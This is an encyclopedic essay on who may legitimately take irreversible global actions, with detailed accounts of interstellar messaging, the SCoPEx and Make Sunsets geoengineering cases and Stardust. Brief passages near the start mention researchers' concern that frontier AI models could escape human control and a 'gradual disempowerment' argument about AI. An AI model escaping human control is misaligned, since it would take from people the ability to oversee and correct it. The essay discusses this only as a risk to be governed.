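# Who may take irreversible actions that affect all of humanity?

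## What does it mean to have authority over an action that cannot be undone?

The question of who may take irreversible actions that affect all of humanity involves political philosophy, international law and the governance of technology. It arises because a single laboratory, company or government can now put everyone at risk by doing something nobody can undo. People have debated the question at length in four cases.

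Messaging extraterrestrial intelligence (METI, or active SETI) means deliberately transmitting signals to possible civilisations around other stars, rather than listening for theirs. A few groups with access to a powerful transmitter have done this since the 1970s. Critics object that any answer would concern the whole planet.

Solar geoengineering would cool the Earth by reflecting a little more sunlight back into space. The form scientists discuss most would put fine particles into the stratosphere, the layer of air above the weather. Nobody has yet used solar geoengineering on a scale that changes the climate, but even very small outdoor experiments have met opposition.

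Gain-of-function research, in the contested sense, makes a pathogen more harmful, more transmissible or harder to counter, usually to learn what might arise naturally. Its defenders hope for earlier warnings and better vaccines, while its critics fear that the altered pathogen will escape or that somebody will copy the method for making it.

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A small number of companies train and release these models and make most of the decisions about them. Some researchers think the models could help people cause mass harm or could escape human control.

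In each case someone, such as a telescope's owner, a research funder or a company's board, already decides in practice whether the action goes ahead. A decision right is this recognised standing to decide, whether it comes from law, ownership, funding or custom. Holding a decision right does not show that the holder ought to have it.

### Ability, legal freedom, justification and authority

Suppose six households jointly own a courtyard with an old oak in it, and have agreed that the residents' meeting decides what happens there. One resident, Tom, has a chainsaw, so he is able to fell the oak. Local law lets any co-owner cut down a tree on shared ground, so he is also legally free to do it. He has noticed that the trunk is rotten and thinks the tree will probably come down within a few years. If he is right, felling it is justified, but he still lacks the authority to decide for the other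 five households. If he fells it while they are away, they can fairly complain even after they have seen the rot.

Change the facts and the pieces separate differently. A preservation order would make the felling illegal without making the trunk any sounder. If the oak were healthy, Tom would be able and legally free to destroy it, and would have no good reason to. And the meeting might vote, wrongly, to keep the oak another year. It would then have made a mistake that it had the authority to make, and Tom would have to put up with it, at least while nothing was about to fall on anybody. (The meeting owns no saw.)

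Authority is the power to settle a question so that others have a duty to respect the outcome, even if they disagree. Most theorists hold that this duty comes from the source of a decision and not from its content, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004). A legislature that sets a speed limit of 55 miles an hour gives drivers a duty they did not have before. Irreversible global actions mostly involve a little weaker duty, which is not to interfere. A country that cooled the planet would need foreigners to leave the project alone and live with the result, but it would not be giving them orders. Some philosophers think that a duty not to interfere can exist without any duty to obey, which makes it easier to defend, though it is still a lot to demand of people who were never consulted.

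A person also cannot acquire authority just by announcing a plan. The legal scholar Lea Brilmayer imagines a board meeting at which the chair makes a proposal, asks for objections, and takes silence as agreement. If a window washer came in and made the same proposal, silence would not count as agreement, because a window washer has no standing to put proposals to the board. A group that announces its intention to message the stars and treats the lack of protest as a mandate is in much the same position as the window washer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that where no authority exists yet, presumably anybody may make a proposal, and humanity has no equivalent of a board. Even then, the proposer would have to ask clearly and give people a real chance to object, and nobody has yet asked all eight billion people in this way.

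Some philosophers doubt that authority adds anything to justification. In the ethics of war, Jeff McMahan, Cécile Fabre and Helen Frowe hold that the rules for war are the same as the rules for violence between individuals. If every killing in a war is justified as defence or as the lesser evil, it does not matter whether a state or a band of volunteers does the killing. By the same reasoning, it would hardly matter who decides to cool the planet by altering the stratosphere, and anyone competent could go ahead if the cooling would do enough good.

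A case in Parry's *Legitimate Authority and the Ethics of War* (2017) shows that someone can have good reasons for an act and still lack the standing to act on them. Angela attacks Vicky, and Rachel could stop her, but Vicky, who is in her right mind, refuses the help. Angela has no right to be spared, so there is a justification for using force against her, but it seems wrong for Rachel to act on it because the interests at stake are Vicky's. This is persuasive for one victim, but Parry concedes that the question gets much harder with groups, whose members want different things, and humanity is the largest group.

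### Legitimacy and the belief in it

Legitimacy is the moral right of a person or body to make a decision for others. Social scientists often use the word to describe what people believe instead. *Political Legitimacy* (2010), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that the sociologist Max Weber considered a regime legitimate if its members had faith in it, whether from tradition, devotion to a leader or trust in its legality. This is more clearly called perceived legitimacy, and a body can have it without the moral right to decide, or the reverse. A popular government may vote to impose a risk on foreigners who had no vote, while a properly constituted safety board may have every right to decide but be widely distrusted.

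Confusing trust with the right to act has practical consequences. The Royal Society's *Solar radiation modification* (2025), a briefing from Britain's academy of sciences, warns that patchy oversight may damage the "perceived legitimacy" of geoengineering research. This warning is about trust, which a research team could repair with better communication without settling whether it had any right to go ahead.

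Legitimacy also differs from getting the answer right. The philosopher Philip Pettit distinguishes whether a social order is just from whether the state imposes it appropriately. By that reasoning, a cooling programme could improve most lives and still be illegitimate. By contrast, Mittiga (2021) argues in *Political Legitimacy, Authoritarianism, and Climate Change* that a government that cannot keep its citizens safe is not legitimate at all, and that in an emergency safety can take priority over democratic procedure. If so, effective action against a catastrophe would itself confer some legitimacy. But the argument concerns governments and their own citizens, and it is hard to see how it would give a government authority over everyone else.

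### How an action can be irreversible

Every loss is irreversible in one sense, because time runs one way. As the legal scholar Sunstein (2008) points out in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, someone who plays tennis instead of working never gets the afternoon back. Sunstein thinks that people who worry about irreversible harm have one of two better ideas in mind. They may mean the loss of options. While nobody knows how bad something will be, it is worth giving something up to stay able to change course. They may also mean the loss of something distinctive in kind, such as a species, which other goods do not replace even if its value is finite.

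Scientists also use the word "irreversible" loosely. *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes* (Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues, 2024) found 91 papers that made substantial use of the idea, about three quarters of which never defined it. Some authors meant that reversal is impossible, as with extinction, while others meant that it won't happen on a timescale that matters to people.

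For decisions by living people, the useful timescale is a human one. An action is irreversible if nobody can undo its main effects within the lifetimes of those affected without unacceptable expense or sacrifice. Deciding what is unacceptable requires a value judgement, which is probably unavoidable. In *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (2018), Sunstein likewise counts a loss as irreparable when people can do something about it, but not enough.

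Actions can meet that definition in quite different ways. A radio message travels at the speed of light, so nothing its sender does later can overtake it. If the target star is twelve light-years away, the message will arrive in twelve years whatever the world decides in the meantime. It may well have no effect, if nobody is listening, but the sender has still irrevocably imposed a chance of harm.

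An escaped pathogen can keep spreading without any further act by the laboratory. If each infected person infects two others, one case leads to about a thousand new cases in the tenth round of infection and about a million in the twentieth. The size of the original mistake is therefore a poor guide to the size of the outbreak. Some escapes die out unaided, and early on doctors may still be able to trace and isolate every case. Later, the odds of eliminating the disease are poor, given that smallpox is the only human disease people have eradicated.

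Information spreads only when people copy it, but copying takes almost no effort. Nobody can withdraw a method for making a virus spread more easily once it is published. The same is true of an AI model's weights, the file of numbers that training produces and that anyone with enough computing power can run. Once strangers have downloaded the file, the company cannot undo the release by deleting its own copy. If the company instead keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access, it can still reverse the release by switching the model off, unless somebody steals the weights.

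The least obvious way an action becomes irreversible is through dependence, when the action is easy to stop but stopping it causes harm. The Royal Society puts the lifetime of particles in the stratosphere at about a year, which means roughly 37% are left after one year and under 5% after three. A fifth of any pulse of carbon dioxide is still in the air after a thousand years. Because the particles mask the warming without removing its cause, somebody has to keep replenishing them, in growing amounts if greenhouse gases keep building up and the target temperature stays the same.

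If the flights stopped, because of a war or because one partner in a joint programme pulled out, the particles would fall out of the air within a few years. The greenhouse gases would remain, and the warming that the particles had held back would arrive quickly, an effect called termination shock. More than half of the rise would probably come in the first decade, and within one or two decades the climate would be close to where it would have been without any cooling. Abruptly ending a programme that had held back only 0.4°C would still cause faster warming than the world has seen in recent decades, and the danger to ecosystems comes largely from the speed of the warming.

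The particles' short life therefore makes the programme hard to stop safely, even though it sounds like a safety feature. A gap of a few months to a year would probably do little harm if the flights then resumed, and cooperating governments could in principle phase the cooling out slowly. But both options require somebody to keep the programme running, perhaps for many decades or even centuries, and the people who start it cannot bind those who would have to continue it.

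*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a comparable dependence on AI. It argues that economies and states serve people tolerably well partly because they need people's work, taxes and spending. As AI replaces human labour, that need weakens, and firms and workers stop investing in skills they expect machines to take over, which makes it harder to go back. People could lose their influence in a way that is effectively irreversible. This argument is about incentives, and its evidence is less firm than the measured lifetime of a particle. It still raises a problem for any theory of authority, because if the loss comes through thousands of small decisions by separate firms, there is no single decision that someone would have needed to authorise.

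### Experiment, capability and deployment

An experiment tests something on a small scale. A capability is the equipment, knowledge and staff to do it at full scale, whether or not anyone does. Deployment is doing it at full scale. Experiments can be far smaller than deployment. In 2022 a project in England released 400 grams of sulphur dioxide from a balloon; cooling the Earth by 1°C would take 8 to 16 million tonnes every year, or 20 to 40 billion times as much. The team behind SCoPEx, a Harvard project, planned to release a few kilograms of particles but cancelled the project in 2024. The Royal Society judges that the field experiments to date appear to have had negligible environmental effects in themselves.

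Messaging extraterrestrial intelligence (METI) has almost no gap between building the capability and deploying it, because the transmitters already exist and a single transmission completes the act. A gain-of-function experiment takes place in a sealed laboratory, and its effects become global only if the pathogen escapes or someone misuses the published research. With frontier AI, training a model builds the capability and releasing the model deploys it.

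The largest solar geoengineering experiments are hard to distinguish from deployment. The climate varies so much naturally that a test with a detectable effect would have to be large enough to count as an attempt to cool the Earth. By one estimate cited by the Royal Society, a three-month test in the tropics would need three times the effect of the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo before satellites could confidently detect the change in the planet's energy balance.

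Most of the experiments that people fought over, then, were neither global nor irreversible. The opposition makes more sense as opposition to what might come next. One concern is that if a team goes ahead with only its funder's approval, the next team can cite it as a precedent, and asking only the funder becomes the custom. This concern is reasonable because custom is one source of decision rights.

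Another concern is momentum, because people with money, careers or patents tied to a technique have reasons to want it to continue. An undisclosed patent interest helped to end SPICE, a British plan to test a balloon delivery system. Momentum can lead to lock-in, where stopping is worse than carrying on, and termination shock is the extreme form of that. Governments that expect a technical fix may also cut emissions more slowly, even if the technique is never deployed, though the size of this effect is still unclear.

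Even so, anyone who treats the first step as if it were the last has to show how one leads to the other. The Royal Society lists nine field projects or programmes. The teams behind two of them cancelled, and a third stopped after a city council raised concerns, which suggests that the momentum can be stopped. Objectors can fairly answer that these projects stopped because of their objections.

Experiments can also lead researchers to abandon a technique by showing that it does not work. Some researchers propose planning for this with "stage gates" that a project must pass before it grows and "exit ramps" that fix in advance when to give up. A ban can also create lock-in, because without a time limit it can be hard to lift even after the uncertainties have shrunk. If caution is meant to keep options open, as in Sunstein's first conception, we also lose some options by remaining ignorant.

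A more useful test of a first step is whether it takes away anybody's power to prevent the second. Releasing 400 grams of sulphur dioxide leaves that power intact, so modest permission may be enough. Publishing a model's weights removes it, and once a message has been sent to a star, there is no second step to prevent. Anyone who publishes weights or sends such a message needs authority for the full consequences at the outset, because they will have no later chance to ask for it.

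## Who has sent messages to other stars, and by what right?

Nobody who has transmitted to another star had a mandate from the rest of humanity. The senders had access to a powerful transmitter and believed, sometimes with good arguments, that using it would do no harm.

### From four authors to half a million

On 16 November 1974 the Arecibo Observatory in Puerto Rico beamed a short binary message at a star cluster about 25,000 light-years away. About four people, led by the astronomer Frank Drake, composed it (Hatfield and Trueblood, *SETI and Democracy*, 2020). *The Last Arecibo Message* (Palencia-Torres, Quiñones-Martínez et al., 2024) describes its purpose as a demonstration of technological prowess. A reply would take another 25,000 years to arrive, so the message seems unlikely to endanger anyone now alive. But it set a pattern in which a few people with access to a telescope made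 the decision among themselves. Three years later NASA was rather more careful with the Voyager records, discs of pictures and music attached to two spacecraft leaving the solar system. It gave a six-person committee about a year to choose the contents, and vetoed some of the choices.

Soviet scientists had started earlier, with a Morse code greeting to Venus in 1962. Vladimir Kotelnikov, who authorised it, later chaired a standing group on extraterrestrial intelligence that treated sending messages as a legitimate aim, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP, 2026), which cites the work of the historian Gabriela Rădulescu. The radio astronomer Alexander Zaitsev continued this approach, using a planetary radar at Evpatoria in Crimea to send the two Cosmic Call transmissions of 1999 and 2003 and the Teen Age Message of 2001. *A Protocol for Messaging to Extraterrestrial Intelligence*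 (2011) lists all three as aimed at nearby stars. An international team worked out targets and contents under Zaitsev's guidance, according to *SETI in Russia, USSR and the post-Soviet space* (2019). People in the United States, Canada and Russia wrote messages for the 2003 transmission.

Zaitsev (2007), in *Sending and Searching for Interstellar Messages*, dismissed the idea that aiming transmissions at other stars was dangerous and proposed using two stronger American radars as well. Zaitsev may have been right about the danger, but had no authority to decide for everybody else.

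The next message from Evpatoria, in 2008, involved far more people. Users of the social network Bebo submitted and voted on the contents of "A Message From Earth", which was sent towards the planet Gliese 581c. Half a million of Bebo's 12 million users took part. A 2012 transmission carried 10,000 Twitter messages, and one by the European Space Agency in 2016 carried 3,775 contributions from the public. Companies have also beamed advertisements into space.

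In October 2017 and May 2018, the Barcelona music festival Sónar and METI International transmitted messages towards Luyten b, a planet 12.36 light-years away (*List of interstellar radio messages*). METI International exists to send such messages. The signals should arrive around 2030, and a radio reply could reach Earth in the early 2040s, when many people now alive would have to live with it. Douglas Vakoch, the group's president, explained in BBC Science Focus' *Should we be signalling our existence to alien life?* that other civilisations may all be listening, as we are, while none transmits. EastMojo (2022) reported that two more teams of astronomers were planning to transmit.

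Senders asked more and more people what to say, but Hatfield and Trueblood's history of these consultations includes no case in which a sender asked the public whether to send anything. The closest thing was a British team's survey of what people thought of sending messages into space without receiving one first, reported in The Optimist Daily's *Today's Solutions* (2024), but respondents were not voting on a transmission. The only official referendum that Hatfield and Trueblood could find on anything close to the subject was in Denver in 2010, when voters rejected a proposal to set up a commission on UFOs by 82% to 18%.

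### The rules cover replies

The people who search for signals have written rules for themselves. In 1989 the International Academy of Astronautics, a non-governmental body, adopted a declaration on what to do after detecting one. Under the declaration, discoverers should verify the signal and then inform other observers and the UN Secretary-General, a step the academy tied to the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. The declaration also said that nobody should reply until "appropriate international consultations" had taken place, but it left the procedure for those consultations to a separate agreement.

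A committee of the academy drafted a supplement in 1995. Under the draft, as Hatfield and Trueblood quote it, no state was to send a communication before international consultations, and states were not to cooperate with people who ignored the principles. That wording does not mention a prior detection, so on its face it could also cover a first message. According to Centauri Dreams, a website on interstellar exploration, members disagreed about whether it should, and the dispute complicated work on a second protocol. The academy presented the draft to the UN's committee on outer space in 2000. In 2010 the academy shortened and updated the 1989 declaration, keeping its main aims.

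The International Academy of Astronautics' current *Declaration of Principles Concerning the Conduct of the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2026) says in its seventh principle that researchers should cooperate with consultations on whether to answer a confirmed signal, held through the United Nations and other broadly representative bodies, and that "no reply should be sent" in the meantime. A footnote excludes messages sent before any detection, so the clause on replies does not cover METI, which people have argued about since 1974. There is also still no procedure for the consultations. The academy has again left it to a separate agreement, as it first did in 1989.

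A press release from the International Academy of Astronautics (2026) says the decision to reply "belongs to all of humanity". If so, it is hard to see why anyone with a transmitter should be free to decide to send a first message. There is some reason to treat the two differently, since a reply goes to somebody known to exist and a first message probably reaches nobody. But a first message that did reach a listener would reveal our existence before any consultation, undermining much of what consultation before a reply is meant to protect.

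Few people responded to the academy's consultations on the update, which also limits its authority. *SETI Post-Detection Protocols* (Garrett, Denning and colleagues, 2025) reports that a task group first asked members of the academy's SETI committee for comments, and about 15% responded. In August 2025 the group invited more than 350 people, including early-career researchers and experts in space law, and received 30 responses to the main form, or fewer than one in eleven. Of the 27 who rated the draft, over 70%, or about twenty people, gave it at least eight out of ten. The press release is less careful and says the process "involved" more than 350 people.

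The committee then voted between December 2025 and January 2026. *A new version of the SETI protocols* (Garrett, Denning and colleagues, 2026) describes the approval rate as very high but gives no figure. The academy's trustees adopted the result. According to *Notes from the Chair* (Garrett, 2025), a simple majority of those voting would have been enough, and the committee could not appoint new members at the time because of a delay over its terms of reference.

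All of this is acceptable for a professional code. A few dozen specialists can agree on how they themselves will behave, and under the clause on replies they agree to hold back, which needs less of a mandate than replying. But they cannot bind outsiders. *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches* (2026) describes all such community rules as "entirely voluntary and unenforceable". First messages lack even voluntary rules, since *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review, finds no policy that guides or limits them.

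### The 2015 call for a worldwide discussion

The best-known attempt to fill that gap came in February 2015, at the annual meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science in San Jose, when a group that included the science fiction author David Brin and Elon Musk called for a worldwide scientific, political and humanitarian discussion before anyone sent a message. They argued that nobody can predict how another civilisation would react. The Space Review's *Who speaks for Earth, and does it really matter?* reports that Brin compared the idea to an earlier pause in genetic engineering research, which scientists had used to work out safety practices, and thought half a billion people might tune in to the discussion.

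However, the signatories did not say who would decide if people still disagreed after the discussion. Seth Shostak, an astronomer who defends METI, objected at the same meeting that he did not know "what the decision metric is". That seems a fair complaint about the statement, but it also applies to the senders, who transmit without an agreed metric.

Shostak mainly argued that the worry comes too late because Earth is already detectable. Radio and television signals and military radar have been leaking into space for decades. At 100 light-years the leakage is 100 to a million times too weak for our own receivers, but Shostak estimated that receivers improve about a hundredfold each century. At that rate, a civilisation one to three centuries ahead of us could detect it, and any civilisation able to threaten us would be at least that advanced. Cortellesi (2020), in *Reworking the SETI Paradox*,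 adds that pollution and city lights are also detectable, and concludes that METI differs only in degree from what we already do.

People still disagree about how detectable Earth is. Brin thinks the signals that leak from Earth are far too weak to notice. The Planetary Society's *How do humans try to communicate with aliens?* suggests that even our strong radars might be detectable only from around the nearest star systems. Aimed beams go further, and NASA sends many to its spacecraft. Space Daily's *Humanity never chose to announce Earth to the galaxy* (2026) describes an analysis of 20 years of NASA's records, which found that an observer on the line through Earth and Mars would have been inside a beam 77% of the time. But most stars are nowhere near that line, and beams meant for spacecraft would reach a planet with life only by accident, whereas METI senders try to target planets that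 might have it.

The deliberate messages may also be faint. *Costs and Difficulties of Large-Scale 'Messaging', and the Need for International Debate* (Billingham and Benford, 2011) examined the 1999 Cosmic Call, sent with up to 150 kilowatts from a 70-metre dish to stars between 32 and 70 light-years away. It concluded that even very nearby civilisations would be very unlikely to detect the message, which weakens both the argument that sending it was dangerous and the argument that it was worth sending.

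A deeper problem with the detectability argument is that it works only if a message adds nothing to the danger, yet people send messages because they hope to raise the chance of contact. A message could raise that chance without adding danger if, as Vakoch suggests is possible, others already know about us and are waiting for a deliberate greeting before they respond. But if a greeting can change what friendly listeners do, it can presumably change what unfriendly ones do too.

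Cortellesi is more convincing in arguing that an attack is unlikely. A civilisation able to cross interstellar space could probably solve its problems at home with fewer resources. If it were a thousand light-years away, it also couldn't know whether its attack would reach a ruined civilisation or one stronger than itself. These arguments are reasonable, but they depend on aliens weighing effort and risk roughly as we would.

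Defenders also say that nobody could enforce a moratorium. Shostak told Inverse that international coordination might happen "in the movies, but not in reality", and the magazine pointed out that a serious amateur with a moderately powerful transmitter could send a reply. If so, the most optimistic group with a transmitter would in effect decide for everyone, a problem philosophers call the unilateralist's curse.

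But the signals that carry furthest need large instruments, which are few and have owners who can refuse access. Cortellesi complains that opponents have "determinedly thwarted" attempts to get time on large radio telescopes. Restriction therefore already works to some extent where it matters most, although the opponents who block telescope time have no more of a public mandate than the senders do. Some critics want more formal restrictions. John Gertz wants governments to ban deliberate signals to other stars that are more powerful than a television broadcast. *The Morality of Interstellar Messaging* (DeMarines and Haramia, 2020) calls for a global, accountable body to make and enforce the rules.

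### Haqq-Misra on what nobody can know in advance

Much of this dispute would go away if somebody could show that contact would be good or bad for us. Haqq-Misra (2018), in *Policy options for the radio detectability of Earth*, argues that nobody can, short of actually finding another civilisation. The paper expresses the value of sending a message, *U*, as

*U* = *pM* − *C*

where *p* is the probability that somebody detects it, *M* is the expected value to humanity of their response, and *C* is the cost of transmitting. The cost is easy to estimate and usually modest. The trouble is *M*, because we don't know whether it is positive or negative. Even a tiny *p* does not make that unimportant. If a message had a one-in-a-billion chance of leading to the death of all eight billion people, the expected toll would be eight lives, which is a lot for a publicity stunt.

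Haqq-Misra's formal proof starts with a hypothetical computer program that takes in all the available evidence and either outputs a verdict, benefit or harm, or stays undecided. A second program halts if and only if the first outputs a verdict. Whether the second program halts is a case of the halting problem, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can solve that problem. Haqq-Misra concludes that the value of contact is undecidable.

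The proof fails because it runs in the wrong direction. Turing showed that no single method can determine, for every program, whether it halts, but many individual programs obviously do. To prove the METI question undecidable, Haqq-Misra would have to show that a method for answering it could also solve the halting problem for every program, which the paper does not do.

The informal argument, which Haqq-Misra takes from the astronomer Alan Penny, does not need the proof. Our evidence about how other civilisations behave comes from one species on one planet, and thinking more will not add to it. This argument may be slightly too strong, because long and thorough searches that found nothing would lower *p*, and people can estimate an expected value without being certain. Still, it is hard to name a research programme that would bring optimists and pessimists much closer on *M*.

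If that is right, a moratorium "until we know more" amounts to a ban until the search for signals succeeds. Supporters of a moratorium would have to defend it on those terms. Haqq-Misra sets out three policies, each of which fills the gap with an assumption:

| Policy | Assumption about contact | What follows for METI |
|---|---|---|
| Precautionary malevolence | Net harm | Send nothing, at least until a search succeeds |
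| Assumed benevolence | Net benefit | Transmit where the cost is worth it |
| Preliminary neutrality | No net value either way | Let anyone pay to transmit, and stop for a global discussion once a civilisation is found |

Setting *M* to zero is an assumption, so preliminary neutrality is not really neutral, even if it sounds modest. It would be quite a coincidence if a chance of catastrophe and a chance of enormous benefit cancelled out exactly. Preliminary neutrality also counts only the sponsor's money as a cost, so a wealthy person willing to pay needs nobody else's agreement. The discussion may come too late to recall the message that prompted it.

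The argument weakens the case for letting astronomers in particular decide whether to send messages. They can say how far a signal will carry and what it will cost, but choosing among Haqq-Misra's assumptions means deciding how to treat a danger that nobody can measure, and astronomers have no special training in that.

### What 2,000 British adults preferred

The British public seems to trust scientists with the decision all the same. In September 2019 the polling company Survation asked 2,000 UK adults, on behalf of Hatfield and Trueblood, how humanity should decide on its response to an unambiguous message from a distant planet. *SETI and Democracy* gives the results:

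| Who should determine the response | Share |
|---|---|
| A team of scientists | 39% |
| Elected representatives | 15% |
| A planet-wide referendum | 11% |
| A citizens' assembly of randomly selected adults | 11% |
| Don't know | 23% |

Scientists were by far the most popular choice but did not get a majority, and the three more political options add up to 37%. Respondents also had to choose a single method. When the researchers asked in person, people mostly wanted a mixture of methods, and a few suggested tossing a coin or leaving the decision to Sir David Attenborough.

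When asked how they would vote in a worldwide referendum on whether to reply, 56% of respondents said they would vote to make contact, 13% would vote against, 10% would not vote, and 21% did not know. Opinion may depend a good deal on the wording or the setting, since a 2015 YouGov poll in Britain found 46% in favour of communication and 33% against.

Hatfield and Trueblood acknowledge that their survey covers one country at an exceptional moment, during the fight over Brexit, when the people they met had little faith in either representatives or referendums. The survey also measures only perceived legitimacy. They think it is no longer enough for a few scientists to act alone, and propose that different parts of the world nominate a team of scientists, who would then consult the public through polls and citizens' assemblies.

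The survey respondents were also imagining a reply to a civilisation that had already made itself known. People who would reply may not want somebody to send a first message on their behalf.

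## Who decided about experiments in the stratosphere?

Before launching anything, the Harvard scientists behind SCoPEx, a proposed experiment in the stratosphere, asked an outside committee whether they should go ahead. Most senders of interstellar messages seem not to have done this. SCoPEx ended without a field test, and people disagree about whether it was right to refuse the experiment or a waste to end it.

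### The flight planned for Kiruna

David Keith and Frank Keutsch started SCoPEx, the Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment, to find out how reflective particles behave in the stratosphere. A balloon would carry 600 kg of equipment to an altitude of about 20 kilometres, release a small amount of calcium carbonate, sulphates or other material, and measure what happened to it. Most research on solar geoengineering relies on computer models, so such measurements would have been useful.

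The team hoped to make the first flight from Kiruna in northern Sweden in June 2021. According to the Keutsch Group, the balloon would have carried neither particles nor any system for releasing them. The team wanted to test the winch and propellers that steered the equipment, along with its power, navigation and communications. The Swedish Space Corporation, which has launched balloons from its base near Kiruna since 1974, would have run the flight. The team estimated that more than 300 balloons flew in the stratosphere in 2019.

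The team had sensible engineering reasons for choosing Sweden: the corporation was free that summer, an American operator had pulled out, and the balloon would land where very few people live. But Kiruna is in the homeland of the Sámi, the Indigenous people of northern Scandinavia, Finland and Russia's Kola Peninsula, and the team had not consulted them.

Harvard set up an external advisory committee for the project in 2019, according to two of its vice provosts (Shaw and Stock, *An Update on SCoPEx*), and the scientists promised not to fly unless the committee formally recommended the flight to Harvard's management. The committee was independent of the scientists, but its role came from Harvard, which could not give it authority over other people's land.

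*Dimming the midnight sun?*, a 2023 study of the dispute, recounts that the Saami Council heard about the flight from the Indigenous Environmental Network, which was part of a campaign against geoengineering. The council, which brings together Sámi associations from four countries, wrote an open letter to the advisory committee, the Swedish Space Corporation and the Swedish government. It objected to the project's aims and complained that nobody had consulted the Sámi.

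Accounts differ on who then cancelled the flight. *Dimming the midnight sun?* credits the Swedish Space Agency, although the Swedish Space Corporation was the operator. The Keutsch Group says the advisory committee recommended suspending all test flights in Sweden until it had heard from the Swedish public, including Indigenous people, and that the team fully agreed. Scientific American's *High-Profile Geoengineering Experiment Shuts Down* reports that the team itself suspended its plans. The Saami Council had no formal power to stop the balloon, but its letter worked because the people with that power took it seriously.

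The council later asked Harvard to scrap the whole project, in a letter that more than 30 Indigenous organisations co-signed. By August 2023 the team had suspended work, and in March 2024 Keutsch gave up the experiment, saying it was time for "other innovative research avenues". In its final report, the committee proposed five reviews for future experiments, covering engineering safety, finances, law, scientific merit and engagement with society. It also advised researchers to start engaging with society as early as possible.

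### Did the Sámi have a right to stop it?

The council could appeal to free, prior and informed consent, the standard under which Indigenous peoples may agree to or refuse projects that affect them before work begins. It also had practical reasons to object early. *Dimming the midnight sun?* describes how Indigenous groups have learned that "consultation" often means being told of a decision already made, and that once developers have spent money on a project, the spending becomes an argument for finishing it. A refusal may therefore work only if it comes at the first step, even when that step is harmless.

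However, the balloon would have released nothing, and the results of later flights might have mattered to billions of people. Nobody consulted them about stopping the project either. The Saami Council is not an elected parliament even for the Sámi, and it does not represent farmers in Bangladesh, who might want to know whether solar geoengineering works or would be a disaster.

The council's two objections support different conclusions. The lack of consultation was a good reason not to fly from Kiruna until the team had consulted the Sámi, but no reason to stop a flight from somewhere else. The objection to the technology, if sound, was a reason not to fly anywhere. But the technology concerns billions of people, and the Sámi are only a few of them. They may have a stronger interest than most, since warming already ices over reindeer pastures, but that entitles them to a serious hearing and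 not to a veto.

Consultation would probably not have changed the Saami Council's mind. When the project ended, the council said it opposed "technological quick fixes" and wanted the world to cut emissions and restore ecosystems instead. The team would still have had to ask the council and accept a refusal in Kiruna.

The outcome looks more like a local refusal than a global veto. The team had not yet chosen a site for the flights that would release particles, and the Swedes did not prevent Harvard from looking elsewhere, although the opposition made that less attractive. The letter to Harvard went well beyond anything the Sámi could claim as residents, but Harvard was free to refuse.

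Asking local people for consent before an experiment has worked at least once. Australian researchers tested cloud brightening near the Great Barrier Reef with the consent of the local Manduburra organisation, which sent an observer. But in Haida Gwaii, off the coast of British Columbia, one of two Haida band councils approved an ocean fertilisation experiment, and many Haida denied that this council spoke for the community. Even researchers who sincerely want consent may therefore get it from people who don't represent the community.

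Thompson (2026) argues in *Reading the Signals* that experiments like SCoPEx failed because activity "outruns legitimacy". Thompson is managing director of the Alliance for Just Deliberation on Solar Geoengineering (DSG), a non-profit. Some people draw the opposite lesson from such cases, that public engagement does not work and researchers should keep it to a minimum. The Australian test gives Thompson's reading some support, but people who live beside a reef have an obvious reason to want it protected, and SCoPEx had nothing comparable to offer people in Kiruna.

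### SPICE and Make Sunsets

The British project SPICE had run into similar trouble a decade earlier. Its team planned to pump water up a hose to a tethered balloon about a kilometre above the ground, but cancelled the test in 2012, partly because of an undisclosed patent interest. As in Kiruna, people were worried about who would control the technique and profit from it, rather than about the test itself.

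In 2022 the American startup Make Sunsets released balloons filled with sulphur dioxide in the Mexican state of Baja California without consultation. The company sells "cooling credits", claiming that one gram of the gas offsets a tonne of carbon dioxide for a year. After an outcry, the Mexican government said it would ban geoengineering, and in 2023 the company said it would halt its operations in Mexico.

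Luke Iseman, the company's founder, told the magazine Noema that nobody had asked for permission to cause climate change, so "we shouldn't have to ask permission to try to fix it" (*Inside Silicon Valley's Grand Ambitions To Control Our Planet's Thermostat*). The people who burned the fuel did wrong others by not asking, but that does not give one victim the right to choose the remedy for all the rest.

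Voluntary consultation can have perverse results because it restrains only the people who are willing to consult. Harvard's team consulted a committee and was then unable to make a flight that would have released nothing, while Make Sunsets released sulphur into the air without consulting anyone. Mexico could do more than a committee because it has laws and police, but its authority ends at its border.

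### Stardust and the authority of a private company

Stardust Solutions has far more money than Make Sunsets and is much more careful in what it claims. Yanai Yedvab and Amyad Spector, two nuclear physicists who used to work for the Israeli government, founded it in 2023. Hiar and Mathiesen (2025) reported in *Global cooling startup raises $60M to test sun-reflecting technology* that its $60 million funding round in October 2025 was the largest ever for a company that aims to cool the Earth with particles, and brought its total to $75 million. The investors include the climate fund Lowercarbon Capital and the Agnelli family's holding company. Stardust hopes to win government contracts to make the particles, spread them and monitor the results.

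Stardust does not claim a right to cool the planet. Yedvab said in 2025 that the company would not deploy its technology until governments authorised it (Meyer, 2025), and one of the company's 2026 papers calls deployment premature. Stardust claims only the right to decide about its own research, much as any other firm developing a lawful product would. This position is defensible and much more modest than Iseman's.

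Much depends on which governments would authorise the flights. A firm that relies on government contracts may need only one rich government as a customer. That government could make the flights legal under its own law, but it would have no authority over any other country's climate. Quentin Scott of the Chesapeake Climate Action Network, an American campaign group, argued in SRM360's *Stardust Reveals Its Particles for Climate Cooling* that no nation, and certainly no company, has the authority to alter the world's sunlight alone.

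In 2026 Stardust published guiding principles and safety requirements. The critics in SRM360's *Stardust Publishes New Details on Its Climate Cooling Plans* thought many of them reasonable but were still unimpressed. Shuchi Talati, who founded DSG, objected that the company had written its own standards, with no independent check, while keeping its particle secret. Janos Pasztor, who wrote a report on Stardust in 2024 that the company endorsed, wanted to know how it was applying the principles.

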